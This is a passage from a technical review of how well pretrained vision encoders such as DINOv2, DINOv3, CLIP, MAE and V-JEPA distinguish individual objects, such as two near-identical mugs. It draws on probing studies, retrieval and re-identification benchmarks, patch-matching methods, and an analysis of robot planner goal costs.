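The training arguments predict pressures, not how much identity a finished encoder retains. Most direct measurements concern vision transformers, the type of network that DINO, CLIP and MAE commonly use, which computes an embedding for each patch of an image. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether these embeddings record which patches belong to the same object, a relation they call IsSameObject. They froze each encoder and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes two patch embeddings $x$ and $y$:

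$$P(\text{same object})=\sigma\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y+b\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and training determines the values of $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$. The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined the objects.

| Encoder | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% |
| Supervised on ImageNet classes | 84.2% |
| CLIP | 82.9% |
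| MAE | 76.3% |
| Always answering "different" | 72.6% |

The 90.2% is less impressive given that a probe could score 72.6% without using the image. Many of the pairs are also easy because the patches come from objects of different categories, such as a mug and a table. Li and colleagues therefore made a harder image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe increasingly separated the cars, but in the later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. This is only one constructed image, but it suggests that planners may confuse similar objects, since they usually compare embeddings from the last layer.

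Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, used similar probes to find out where the signal breaks down. For two patches of one object, the probability that the probe joins them falls with the distance $d$ between them:

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

In this formula, $a$ is the height of the part that fades, $\lambda$ sets how quickly it fades, and $c$ is the floor that remains at any distance. With DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of photographs with outlined objects, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, with $\lambda$ at about 5.5 patches. The probe did worst on large objects, correctly joining only 61.6% of pairs within the largest objects on ADE20K, compared with 97.5% within the smallest.

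Singal's other finding matters more for the two mugs. When two patches came from different objects, the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to reject the pair if the objects belonged to the same class. The gap remained after matching pairs for distance (12.6 points) and for object size (13.1). On COCO, it was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 among small objects. Cosine similarity with a threshold showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so similar-looking patches explain less than half of the probe's 12-to-13-point gap. Singal suggests that the floor $c$ reflects category rather than identity, because the floor and the gap tend to rise and fall together from layer to layer. This explanation is tentative because Singal measured only four layers in each model.

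Both studies make MAE look like a poor choice. Singal's probe scored 0.54 on it, against 0.85 on CLIP. The score is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so 0.5 is chance. But Engstler, Melas-Kyriazi and Rupprecht (2023), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Features for Learning Unsupervised Instance Segmentation*, had found the opposite for photographs with several objects of one category. They grouped patches by the similarity of their features, without training a probe, and measured how well the groups recovered the outlined objects:

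| Objects of the same category in the photograph | MAE, COCO | DINO, COCO | MAE, PASCAL VOC | DINO, PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8% | 21.0% | 31.7% | 38.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 5.9% | 18.1% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 4.7% |

DINO was better at finding an object that was the only one of its kind, but MAE was better when there were two or more. Engstler and colleagues suggest that predicting pixels produces features that depend less on category. They also observe that MAE's groups tend to divide the image by position, so MAE may separate two mugs because they are in different places, without encoding much about how they differ.

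*Objects as Addresses* (2026) tested whether the similarity of patch embeddings from eight encoders can distinguish objects of the same category in the same photograph. To control for position, the test contained as many same-object pairs of patches as different-object pairs at each distance and direction. This control was needed because distance alone otherwise scored an AUC of 0.79 on COCO. With position controlled, embedding similarity scored only 0.55 to 0.63.

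The signal was stronger in attention, the mechanism by which each patch gathers information from other patches. The best attention-related measure for each encoder scored between 0.62 and 0.81. On PASCAL VOC, MAE scored 0.812, DINOv3 0.810, CLIP 0.779 and the encoder trained on class labels 0.648. MAE's low scores in the probe studies therefore don't mean that it lacks the information. Singal and Li's team both looked for the information in the patch embeddings, and most of the pairs in Li's test did not require MAE to separate objects of the same kind.

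Attention separates identical objects by their positions, which also limits its use. *Objects as Addresses* pasted pixel-identical copies of a zebra into one scene, so only their positions could distinguish them. The patches of each copy gathered information from their own region of the image, and when one copy moved, its region moved too. This could help a robot keep two mugs separate within a frame, but not identify which of them appears in last week's photograph. A planner that compares final embeddings doesn't use these attention patterns anyway. When the researchers grouped DINOv2's patches into objects, an attention component gave an agreement score of 0.615, where 1 is perfect, and the final embeddings gave 0.289.

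### Recognising one object in two photographs

A goal image requires a different ability, because the mug in the photograph and the mug on the table appear in separate images. Geusen and Konukoglu measured both abilities in the same encoders. In the first test, they trained a probe to classify whether two patches in one photograph belonged to one object or to two objects of the same category. The second test used NAVI, a collection that shows each object in different poses, lighting and surroundings. They stored five embeddings of each object and matched every remaining photograph to the nearest stored embedding.

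| Encoder | Same category, one photograph (AUC) | Same object, new photograph (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| SlotMIM | 0.836 | 39.2% |
| MAE | 0.836 | 64.4% |
| CP² | 0.702 | 73.7% |
| Geusen and Konukoglu's encoder | 0.850 | 77.5% |
| DINOv2 | 0.833 | 97.2% |
| DINOv3 | 0.871 | 98.6% |

SlotMIM, which learns to divide images into regions, matched MAE and DINOv2 on the first test and was by far the worst on the second. CP², which pastes crops of one photograph onto another during training, had the opposite results. The scores in the first column may partly reflect position, since the test did not match pairs for distance.

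The two DINO models learned from 1,000 to 10,000 times as many images as the others, so their lead doesn't prove that self-distillation is the better training task. Their accuracy also doesn't show that they can tell similar objects apart, because the NAVI score doesn't separate those mistakes from other errors. Image-search benchmarks such as ILIAS are a harder test. The team also gave every encoder the true outline of the object, which a robot would have to find for itself.

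Geusen and Konukoglu then added the parts of their own training method one at a time. Aligning objects instead of whole images lowered accuracy on NAVI from 55.6% to 51.2%, apparently because the embeddings still encoded the surroundings. Adding a loss that separates objects within a photograph raised accuracy to 56.2%. Cutting objects out and pasting them into other photographs raised it to 78.3%, while the same-category AUC stayed at 0.851. The new photograph shares only the pasted object with the original, so the network can't match the two by their backgrounds. The team trained each version only once, but a gain of 22 points is unlikely to be chance.

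The effect of captions is hard to judge from public models, because CLIP usually learns from far more images than DINO. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed that difference by training both from scratch with the same architecture, the same 10 million images and 20 passes through the data. A simple classifier on the frozen embeddings then gave these accuracies:

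| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, general categories | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Stanford Cars, models of car | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| CUB, species of bird | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers, kinds of flower | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Captions can name a car model or a bird species, so CLIP's lead on cars and birds is consistent with the argument about shared captions. These tests measure how well an encoder separates finer categories, which suits a same-product goal, but none of them requires it to distinguish two cars of the same model. A classifier can also use differences that contribute very little to the distance a planner minimises.

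Liu and colleagues also compared the embeddings directly. Pictures of different letters and digits had an average cosine similarity of 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated them more. DINO separated simple patterns such as grids and dots slightly more, at 0.478 against 0.497 for CLIP, but this difference is too small to guide the choice of encoder. In photographs, DINO seemed to respond more to colour and style, and CLIP to the type of object and any text. CLIP may therefore be the better choice if the user's mug differs from its lookalike in a printed name, and DINO if it differs in glaze.

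### Making a shortlist

For the grandmother's mug, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are the strongest candidates to test first, because they recognised objects across photographs far better than the other encoders. Their weakness is that they merge objects of the same class, as Singal measured. An intermediate layer is worth testing as well as the last one, since Li and colleagues found that objects of the same kind separated best in the middle of DINOv2. MAE is a reasonable candidate for keeping two mugs apart within a frame, but its NAVI result gives little reason to rely on it for matching a goal photograph.

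V-JEPA 2 is convenient because it comes with a ready-made robot predictor, but none of these comparisons included it, and *Objects as Addresses* leaves video models to future work. A team that prefers another encoder has to train a new predictor for it, as Alrasheed and colleagues did.

If every candidate encoder merges the two mugs, further training can target the missing detail. One option is to paste cut-outs of objects into new scenes, which doesn't require hand-drawn outlines. Geusen and Konukoglu's encoder reached 78.3% on NAVI with hand-drawn outlines and 66.7% with outlines from an automatic tool. Another option is to label some of the training data with the outcome that depends on the mark. In Pendharkar's experiment, the reward depended on the corner patch, and the network retained the patch when it was also trained to predict the reward. Labelling 2% of the steps was enough to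 raise the classifier's accuracy from chance to 77%.

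## Testing encoders with retrieval and re-identification

Shortlisted encoders should be tested on a task where the wrong answer can be another object of the same kind, such as instance retrieval. In instance retrieval, a program receives a photograph of one object (the query) and has to find other photographs of that object in a large collection (the gallery). Re-identification is the same task for a person, animal or object previously recorded by a camera in another place or at another time. In both tests, the program usually turns each photograph into one embedding and sorts the gallery by cosine similarity to the query. Neither test uses a robot or a world model, so a poor result points to the encoder or to the way the program compares embeddings.

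### Scoring a ranked list

The simplest score is recall at 1, also called top-1 accuracy. It is the share of queries for which the first photograph in the sorted list shows the right object. Average precision also counts the matches further down. For a query with $R$ matching photographs in a gallery of $N$, it is

$$AP=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{N}P(k)\,\mathrm{rel}(k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ results that match, and $\mathrm{rel}(k)$ is 1 if result $k$ is a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the gallery holds two photographs of the user's mug and the program ranks them first and fourth. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The mean of this value over all queries is the mean average precision, or mAP, which many papers multiply by 100.

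Recall at 1 and average precision can differ widely. If the gallery holds ten photographs of the mug and the program ranks one of them first but never finds the other nine, it scores 100% on recall at 1 and 10% on average precision. For a robot that has to pick up one object, recall at 1 is closer to the task.

### One object among 100 million photographs

*ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tests retrieval of 1,000 objects, including products, artworks and buildings. It has 1,232 query photographs, mostly on plain backgrounds, and 4,715 photographs that show the same objects in clutter, partly hidden or far from the camera. The gallery contains those 4,715 photographs and about 100 million distractors, which are Flickr photographs that show none of the objects. Nobody could check that many pictures by hand, so the team chose objects that had not appeared in public before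 2014, when the Flickr collection was compiled. The score is mAP over the first 1,000 results, and a match ranked lower counts as missed.

ILIAS puts all indistinguishable objects into one class, so a second mug from the same production run counts as a correct answer. Where a photograph showed several such copies, the team drew a box around each. Grouping copies this way suits the same-product and same-marks requirements, but it means the test can't measure whether an encoder finds the same physical object.

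ILIAS is also easier in one respect than telling apart the mugs in a cupboard, because the team asked its collectors for objects with unusual shapes, colours or textures. It rejected a cutlery holder because the plain design might already have near-copies on Flickr, and a plain blue mug would probably have failed for the same reason. Fine damage is also hard to see in the pictures, which the team stored at 500 pixels on the longer side. In a quarter of the matching photographs, the object fills 7% of the picture or less. A ten-centimetre mug that fills 7% of a square picture of that size is about 130 pixels across, so a two-millimetre chip is less than three pixels wide.

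Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues keep a newer table of results on the project's website. These are the scores against the full 100 million distractors, first with the encoder's own embeddings and then with a trained linear layer on top:

| Encoder (large version) | Training | Own embeddings | With linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-MIM, 14 million images | Masked images | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| EVA-MIM, 38 million images | Masked images | 4.7 | 6.1 |
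| CLIP, 336 pixels | Captions | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| SigLIP2, 512 pixels | Captions | 20.8 | 31.3 |
| Perception Encoder, 336 pixels | Captions | 22.0 | 33.4 |
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | 26.5 | 28.3 |

DINOv3 is the best of these encoders without adaptation, which supports shortlisting it. The masked-image encoder is far behind, as MAE was on NAVI. But the encoders differ in training data and resolution as well as training task. DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images and DINOv2 from 142 million. The table lists the pixel sizes used in training, but the test used 768 pixels for DINOv3, 724 for SigLIP2, and 512 for CLIP and the Perception Encoder. Resolution has a large effect on the score. On a smaller version of the test with 5 million distractors, the same DINOv2 model scored 18.5 at 724 pixels and 9.7 at 224. A robot that feeds its encoder 256-pixel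 frames is therefore unlikely to match the published score.

With SigLIP2, searching by a detailed written description worked almost as well as searching by photograph (19.8 against 20.8). With the earlier SigLIP, averaging the text and image similarities raised the score by 6.1 points over using the image alone, so the two kinds of query seem to fail on different objects.

Meta's own tests give DINOv3 a much larger lead. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, ranked photographs of landmarks in Oxford and Paris, artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, and present-day street views of Amsterdam against historical ones:

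| Encoder (largest version) | Oxford, hard | Paris, hard | Met | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 25.1 | 60.9 | 13.9 | 15.5 |
| Perception Encoder | 32.7 | 68.9 | 10.6 | 23.1 |
| DINOv2 | 58.2 | 84.6 | 44.6 | 48.9 |
| DINOv3 | 60.7 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

DINOv2 scores more than twice as high as SigLIP 2 on Oxford but lower on ILIAS. The difference in subject matter probably explains much of this. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues point out that DINOv2's training data includes landmark and artwork collections, and that within ILIAS it beats SigLIP on architecture and sculpture despite scoring lower overall. An encoder's results on buildings and paintings are therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on everyday objects such as mugs.

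### Information that the plain comparison leaves unused

The linear layer in the ILIAS table multiplies an embedding by a matrix $W$ and outputs 512 numbers. It was trained on a million labelled images from eight domains, with about 190,000 classes in total, while the encoder stayed frozen. The layer receives only the embedding, so it can't restore a detail that the encoder dropped. If $f(x_1)=f(x_2)$, then $Wf(x_1)=Wf(x_2)$. The information that raised SigLIP2's score from 20.8 to 31.3 was therefore already in its embeddings, but the plain cosine comparison gave it too little weight.

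Reweighting an embedding can help a comparison pick the right object. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for the viewing angle and one for an identifying mark. The goal photograph of the user's mug gives (0, 1), a new view of that mug gives (3, 1), and a lookalike seen from the original angle gives (0, −1). The right mug is 3 away from the goal and the lookalike is 2 away, so the comparison picks the lookalike. A layer that halves the first number reduces the distance to the right mug to 1.5 and leaves the lookalike at 2, so the comparison picks the right mug.

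Encoders trained on captions gained the most. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues suggest that this is because caption training never compares two images directly. DINOv2 gained nothing on the full test. The results also depended on the training labels. A layer trained only on artworks from the Metropolitan Museum cut SigLIP's score from 19.6 to 7.6, while one trained on all eight domains raised it to 28.9. Adapting an encoder to a narrow set of objects could easily make it worse on everything else.

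Re-ranking adds information from local descriptors, which are embeddings of small image regions. The program first picks the 1,000 photographs whose whole-image embeddings are most similar to the query's, then compares their local descriptors with the query's. AMES, a small network trained to compare sets of local descriptors, raised the adapted SigLIP's score from 28.9 to 35.6. A much simpler rule, which matches each query descriptor to the most similar one in the other photograph and adds up the similarities, reached 32.5. All these descriptors came from a base-size DINOv2 model whose whole-image embedding scores only 9.4 on the same test. Its patch embeddings evidently contain details about particular objects that are largely lost when the model summarises the picture in a single vector.

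Better comparison of the adapted SigLIP's 1,000 candidates could raise the score only to 56.0, though, even with a perfect judge, because many matches never reach that shortlist. Blanking out everything outside the object's box in the matching photographs raised the score from 28.9 to 62.4, and cropping to the box and enlarging it brought the score to 69.4. More than half of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore came from pictures in which the object was small or surrounded by clutter. A low ILIAS score doesn't mean that an encoder confuses one mug with another at close range.

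Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *FoundYou*, re-ranked shortlists from SigLIP, which they used without adaptation. The shortlists score 19.6 before re-ranking. AMES raised this to 26.4, while PDM, a 2024 method that matches objects with features from the image generator Stable Diffusion, lowered it to 14.7. On PerMIR, a gallery of only 432 images, PDM had scored 65.3 and AMES 38.2, so a method that does well in a small gallery can evidently make a large search worse.

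The paper's own method starts from SAM 2, Meta's model for outlining an object and following it through a video. Ranking photographs by SAM 2's built-in estimate of whether the object is present gave a score of 3.5. The researchers then froze SAM 2, added small trainable layers and a scoring head, and trained these on pairs of images in which the wrong answers were the most similar ones DINOv2 could find. This raised the score to 32.5, while retraining all of SAM 2 gave only 13.8. The result is weaker evidence than the linear layer's that the encoder already held unused information, because the added layers work inside the encoder and can compute new features. It does suggest that learning to follow objects in video is a useful start for recognising them in photographs. In a separate comparison, using four query photographs instead of one raised the score from 30.1 to 34.2.

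### Several near-identical objects in one picture

*Where is My Mug?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents PerMultiSeg, the most relevant test for the user with two mugs. A program receives a reference picture of one object and must outline that object in a second picture. The second picture contains 3.67 objects of the target's category on average, and the distractors had to be the same product in the same colour as the target. They differ from it only in details such as wear, labels, contents and pose. The test has 1,079 target pictures, 2,147 references and 45 categories, mostly manufactured goods such as mugs, bottles and shoes.

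The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each object, it divides the area that the drawn and true outlines share by the total area that they cover together. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with three older ones, all of which place points on the target and pass them to SAM, the still-image predecessor of SAM 2, to draw the outline:

| Method | PerSeg, one object per picture (mIoU) | PerMultiSeg (mIoU) | PerMultiSeg, proposal recall |
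|---|---|---|---|
| PerSAM | 89.3 | 21.7 | 34% |
| PDM | 95.4 | 23.7 | 31% |
| P²SAM | 95.7 | 31.6 | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 95.8 | 80.1 | 90% |

A score of 95 on PerSeg shows only that a method can find the one mug in a picture, which it could do by recognising mugs in general. On PerMultiSeg, PerSAM and P²SAM produced an acceptable outline of the right object about 25% of the time, while picking at random from an average of 3.67 objects would be right about 27% of the time.

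Proposal recall is the share of cases in which a method's candidates include the right object. Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the last column that the older methods fail mainly because they never propose the right object. But the comparison favours their method, because an older method succeeds only if one of its few points lands on the target, while theirs succeeds if any of its boxes, often 20 or more, overlaps the target well enough. In a fairer check, they gave P²SAM the same boxes, and its score fell from 31.6 to 22.1. Having the right candidate available did not help P²SAM because it could not tell that candidate from the others.

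The paper's own method failed in two ways on 1,971 test pairs. In 8.4% of pairs, no box covered the target. When a box did cover it, the method produced an acceptable outline of the right object 86% of the time, failing about one time in seven. That 86% is the closest published figure to a success rate for a shelf of similar mugs.

The result may also be optimistic for a robot. The team removed the background from each reference picture, and the target was always present, so the method was never tested on scenes with no match. Distractors may differ from the target in pose, so a program might get some pairs right because the target happens to be in the same pose in both pictures. The team also describes a case where the target's label faced away from the camera and the method chose a distractor showing a similar label, a failure that would be common in a kitchen.

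### How top-K Sinkhorn matching works

Nguyen and colleagues compare objects patch by patch because an average hides where two objects differ. Geusen and Konukoglu, by contrast, averaged the patch embeddings inside each object's outline for their NAVI test. The method, called top-K Sinkhorn, works like this:

1. An encoder turns the reference object and one candidate into $N$ patch embeddings each.
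2. The program computes a cost $C_{jk}$ for every pair, the squared distance between reference patch $j$ and candidate patch $k$.
3. It looks for the cheapest way to pair the two sets. A table $P$ records how much of each reference patch goes to each candidate patch, and every patch must use up the same total weight:

$$OT_\epsilon=\min_P\;\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}C_{jk}+\epsilon\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}\log P_{jk}$$

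4. The second term spreads the pairings out a little, which allows a fast procedure, the Sinkhorn algorithm, to solve the problem. The solver also returns one number for each patch, $f_j$ on the reference side and $g_k$ on the candidate side, and these divide the total between the patches:

$$OT_\epsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j f_j+\frac{1}{N}\sum_k g_k$$

5. The program sorts the numbers on each side, keeps the lowest third and adds them up. The patches it drops are those with the worst matches.
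6. It adds this patch distance, with a weight of 0.75, to the cosine distance between the two whole-object embeddings, with a weight of 0.25. The candidate with the lowest total wins.

Dropping the patches with the highest costs can help when an object is partly covered. Suppose each mug has six patches, and a hand covers two of them on the correct mug. Its patch costs might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 2.1, for a total of 5.0. An uncovered lookalike might have costs of 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, for a total of 3.8, so the program would choose it instead. If the program keeps only the two lowest costs for each mug, the correct mug scores 0.2 and the lookalike 0.8, so it chooses the correct mug.

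Trimming can also remove the evidence that distinguishes two objects. If a lookalike mug matches the reference everywhere except at a chip in the rim, the chip's patch matches worst, so trimming removes it. The two mugs then get almost the same patch score, and only the whole-object embedding can separate them. Trimming suits objects that differ over much of their surface and may be partly hidden. For an object with a single small mark, comparing a close-up of the mark is safer.

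On the 135 validation pairs, the score was 83.9 with whole-object embeddings alone, 85.0 with all patches and 88.0 with the best third. One changed choice moves the score by about 0.7 points, so trimming improved the outcome on roughly four pairs. With the weights tuned separately for each version, the gain shrinks to 1.7 points. The case for trimming is therefore thin, but the case for comparing patches is stronger, especially with the DINO models:

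| Encoder | Whole-object embedding | Best patch matching |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.9 | 88.0 |
| SigLIP-2 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| DINOv2 | 67.0 | 80.7 |
| DINOv3 | 65.2 | 78.3 |
| CLIP | 71.4 | 74.8 |

DINOv3 leads the plain ILIAS ranking but comes fourth here, behind DINOv2. BLIP-2, which was trained on images and text, comes first. A team that chose its encoder using the ILIAS ranking alone would have missed the best one for this task.

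### Products and parts

Many real searches are for one exact product, such as the right replacement for a broken clip in a car door. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (Govindappa, 2026) compares general encoders with models from nyris, a visual product search company that employs the author. One of the private datasets contains 12,531 fasteners, many of which differ only slightly in shape or size. The gallery consists of about 200,000 computer renderings, and the queries are photographs from industrial settings. DINOv3, the best general encoder on this dataset, ranked the right fastener first for 26.4% of queries, compared with 63.4% for the company's general-purpose model.

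The gap was much smaller on two other catalogues. On tools and building materials, the company's model scored 29.0% and Meta's Perception Encoder about 25%. A specialised car-parts model scored 32.5% on car parts, while the best general model scored 28.2%. Even the specialised models therefore put the wrong product first in most searches of these catalogues.

The ranking warrants caution because the company built both the leading model and the private datasets, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on those datasets. The benchmark also ran DINOv3 at 224 pixels and the company's models at 336, and DINO models perform much worse at low resolution. Still, a large gain on fasteners from industrial training data is plausible, because training on general image collections does little to teach an encoder to tell one bolt from another, and house keys pose a similar problem.

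### People, changed clothes and kitchen objects

Research on recognising people shows how an encoder can learn the wrong clue. In short-term tests, a person walks past several cameras in the same clothes, so clothing is good evidence of identity. *Not All Starting Points Are Equal* (2025), which studies how pre-training affects person identification, notes that a directly fine-tuned CLIP encoder does well in this setting. When people change clothes, CLIP relies too much on clothing, and researchers have added separate modules to steer it towards other features. A robot that delivers letters on different days needs to be tested on people who have changed clothes, because a high short-term score could come from recognising their clothing.

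Specialised systems now often start from a general encoder. *DRFormer* (2026) combines DINO with CLIP and reports that DINO captures fine detail while CLIP captures the image's broader meaning. *FM-ReID* (2026) builds on DINOv3 and adds a trained step that selects useful patches before summarising them. *Generalizable Object Re-Identification via Visual In-Context Prompting* (2025) argues that DINOv2's features are too coarse for re-identification, but that fine-tuning on one category risks making them worse on others. It therefore keeps the encoder frozen and uses a few example images to strengthen distinguishing details, such as logos and textures, and suppress the background. This agrees with the ILIAS results, in which a frozen encoder held more information than a plain comparison used.

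A benchmark of animals or vehicles can show whether an encoder distinguishes individuals only if its labels identify them. DINOv3 reaches 89.8% on iNaturalist 2021, but the labels there are species, so the score doesn't show whether the encoder could find one particular cat. Stanford Cars similarly labels only the model of car.

Klepachevskyi, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Object Re-Identification in Egocentric Kitchen Videos via Multi-Stage SAM3 Feature Fusion*, tested frozen encoders on household objects. They used ten cluttered videos from cameras that people wore while cooking, cut out each handled object and asked the program to find other pictures of the same physical object:

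| Encoder | Top-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, base | 74.2% | 11.0 |
| CLIP | 77.3% | 35.5 |
| DINOv2, base | 77.4% | 41.6 |
| I-JEPA | 81.7% | 32.1 |
| DreamSim | 85.2% | 45.3 |
| SAM 3 | 87.2% | 45.1 |
| Combined method | 89.3% | 52.8 |

The combined method removes the background, joins embeddings from SAM 3, DINOv2 and CLIP, compares outlines and then re-ranks the results. Joining the embeddings contributed the most, since mAP fell by 5.5 points without it.

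The top-1 figures probably overstate how well the encoders would recognise an object that a robot meets again after a long gap. The team randomly put three quarters of the cut-outs in the gallery and used the rest as queries, so the gallery can contain an almost identical picture taken just before or after the query. The much lower mAP suggests that the encoders had trouble with the other pictures, where the object had turned or a hand covered it. DINOv3's mAP of 11.0 is oddly low given its top-1 accuracy and its record elsewhere. Klepachevskyi and colleagues think its training doesn't transfer well to close-range kitchen objects. The test used only ten videos, so the result is a reason to try DINOv3 in the user's own kitchen before relying on it.

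### Retrieval with V-JEPA embeddings

I-JEPA, the still-image relative of V-JEPA, did fairly well at finding one match in the kitchen test. Direct retrieval tests of the V-JEPA video encoders are recent. *MV-JEPA* (2026) trains V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 further so that they recognise the same thing from different viewpoints, and compares the results with the original frozen encoders. It uses three collections: MVImgNet2.0, which shows objects from many angles, and two sets of product photographs, ABO and Stanford Online Products (SOP). The first row below subtracts the reported gains from the final scores:

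| Encoder | MVImgNet2.0 | ABO | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, giant version, original | 61.8% | 46.7% | 45.9% |
| The same encoder after further training | 73.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| V-JEPA 2, large version, after further training | 66.4% | 62.2% | 47.6% |

These figures are recall at 1. ABO is the most informative of the three because each query has a gallery of 20 products from its own category. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time, so V-JEPA 2.1 clearly preserves a good deal about particular products, but it still ranks the wrong one first in more than half of the searches. In the examples that *MV-JEPA* shows, the original V-JEPA 2 retrieves a different product of the same category, which is the mistake that the user with two mugs wants to avoid. Further training on multiple views reduces the problem, though a planner would need a new predictor to use the improved encoder.

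Two other projects apply V-JEPA to people. *SCOUT* (2026) searches for a person from a written description, using a trained network that takes frozen V-JEPA features as input. *Human-JEPA* (2026) compares frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2.1 and DINOv3, on Market-1501, a standard collection for person re-identification. It trains the same small recognition network on top of each encoder. Tests that rely on a trained network can show that identity is recoverable from an embedding, but not that a planner's plain distance between embeddings would reflect it.

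### From 100 million photographs to five mugs

An encoder's ILIAS score, such as 26.5, can't be converted into how often the encoder will pick the wrong mug. The score is an average precision, not a success rate, and it also falls when an object is small or surrounded by clutter. Even an exact success rate on ILIAS would not transfer to other settings, because the error rate depends on how many wrong candidates there are and how closely they resemble the target.

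Two imaginary encoders make the difference clear. Suppose that each query has one matching photograph, and that a random distractor ranks above it with a small probability, independently of the others. If $\lambda$ is the average number of distractors that do so, the mean average precision is close to

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}$$

With encoder A, each distractor has a one in ten million chance of ranking above the match, so among 100 million distractors $\lambda$ is 10 and the score is 0.10. With encoder B the chance is one in a billion, so $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the score is 0.95. But if the target is on a shelf with four lookalikes, and each lookalike beats it 1% of the time with A and 20% with B, then A makes a mistake in about 4% of attempts ($1-0.99^4$) and B in 59% ($1-0.8^4$). This could happen if encoder B is excellent at distinguishing mugs from other objects but poor at distinguishing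 one mug from another.

Real results show both effects on a smaller scale. The adapted SigLIP scored 41.8 with 5 million random distractors, but 34.3 when Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues instead used the 5 million pictures most likely to show the same categories as the queries. The ranking of the encoders also changed with the size of the gallery. DINOv2 came last of five with no distractors, but overtook two of the others at 100 million.

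Converting a score from a small gallery takes less extrapolation but is still unreliable. V-JEPA 2.1 found the right product among 20 in 46.7% of searches on ABO. If each of the 19 wrong products had the same independent chance of outscoring the right one, that chance would be about 4%, and the encoder would be right about 85% of the time among five products. But wrong products don't all have the same chance, and two mugs from one set resemble each other more than most pairs of products in a category do, so the real figure for the user's shelf could be much lower.

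The better approach is to measure it on the shelf:

1. Photograph each of the five mugs 20 times with the robot's own camera. Vary the light, the angle and the position, and hide part of the mug in some pictures.
2. Compute the embeddings at the resolution and from the layer that the planner will use, and compare them with the planner's own distance. A good result with cropped pictures and cosine similarity may not carry over to L1 distance on whole frames.
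3. In each trial, take one photograph of the target as the goal, then one new photograph of every mug. Count how often a lookalike is closer to the goal than the target is.
4. Calculate the identity margin, which is the distance from the target to its nearest lookalike minus the usual distance between two views of the target.

Suppose two views of the target are usually 0.3 apart and the nearest lookalike is 0.4 away. The identity margin is 0.1, so the target will usually be closer to the goal photograph than the lookalike is. But if the handle faces away, the target may be 0.5 from the goal photograph, which makes the lookalike the closer match. The test therefore needs to count mistakes as well as measure the margin. It also needs enough trials, because even after 100 independent trials without a mistake, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

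## Setting a goal cost that gives identity enough weight

A robot can move the wrong mug even if its encoder can distinguish the two mugs. The planner adds the difference between the mugs to every other difference between the predicted view and the goal image. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes that planners of this kind rank candidate plans by that total alone. The difference between the mugs therefore affects the choice only if it is large enough compared with the rest.

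Suppose the planner uses squared latent distance as its goal cost. This is 1.0 when the user's mug is 10 cm from its place in the goal image, and 0.09 when the lookalike is exactly in that place. If the embedding shifts by the same amount for each centimetre the mug moves, a displacement of $d$ centimetres gives a squared distance of $0.01d^2$, which is 0.09 at 3 cm and 0.16 at 4 cm. The lookalike in the exact place therefore has a lower goal cost than the user's mug whenever the user's mug is more than 3 cm from that place.

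In this example, the embedding captures the difference between the mugs, but the plain distance gives that difference too little weight. The same was true in the retrieval tests, where a linear layer improved the results.

### When substitution minimises the cost

A planner that looks $T$ movements ahead compares the best result it can reach with each mug. Let $e_R$ and $e_L$ be the smallest distances from the goal position at which it can leave the right mug and the lookalike within those $T$ movements. Let $k$ be the cost per square centimetre, $\delta^2$ the cost of having the lookalike in the right pose, and $v$ the cost of any way in which the right mug no longer matches its photograph, such as a turned handle or a new chip. If these differences affect separate parts of the embedding, and the mug left behind adds the same cost either way, substitution minimises the cost when

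$$\delta^2+k\,e_L^2<v+k\,e_R^2$$

With $v=0$, this becomes

$$e_R^2-e_L^2>\frac{\delta^2}{k}$$

In the mug example the right-hand side is 0.09 / 0.01, or 9 square centimetres. Suppose that the lookalike starts 12 cm from the goal position and the user's mug 30 cm away, and that each movement can carry a mug up to 13 cm, about the limit in the V-JEPA 2-AC trials. Leaving out the movements needed to reach and grip a mug, the costs are:

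| Movements ahead | Right mug ends | Cost with right mug | Cost with lookalike | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 cm away | 2.89 | 0.09 | Lookalike |
| 2 | 4 cm away | 0.16 | 0.09 | Lookalike |
| 3 | On the spot | 0 | 0.09 | Right mug |

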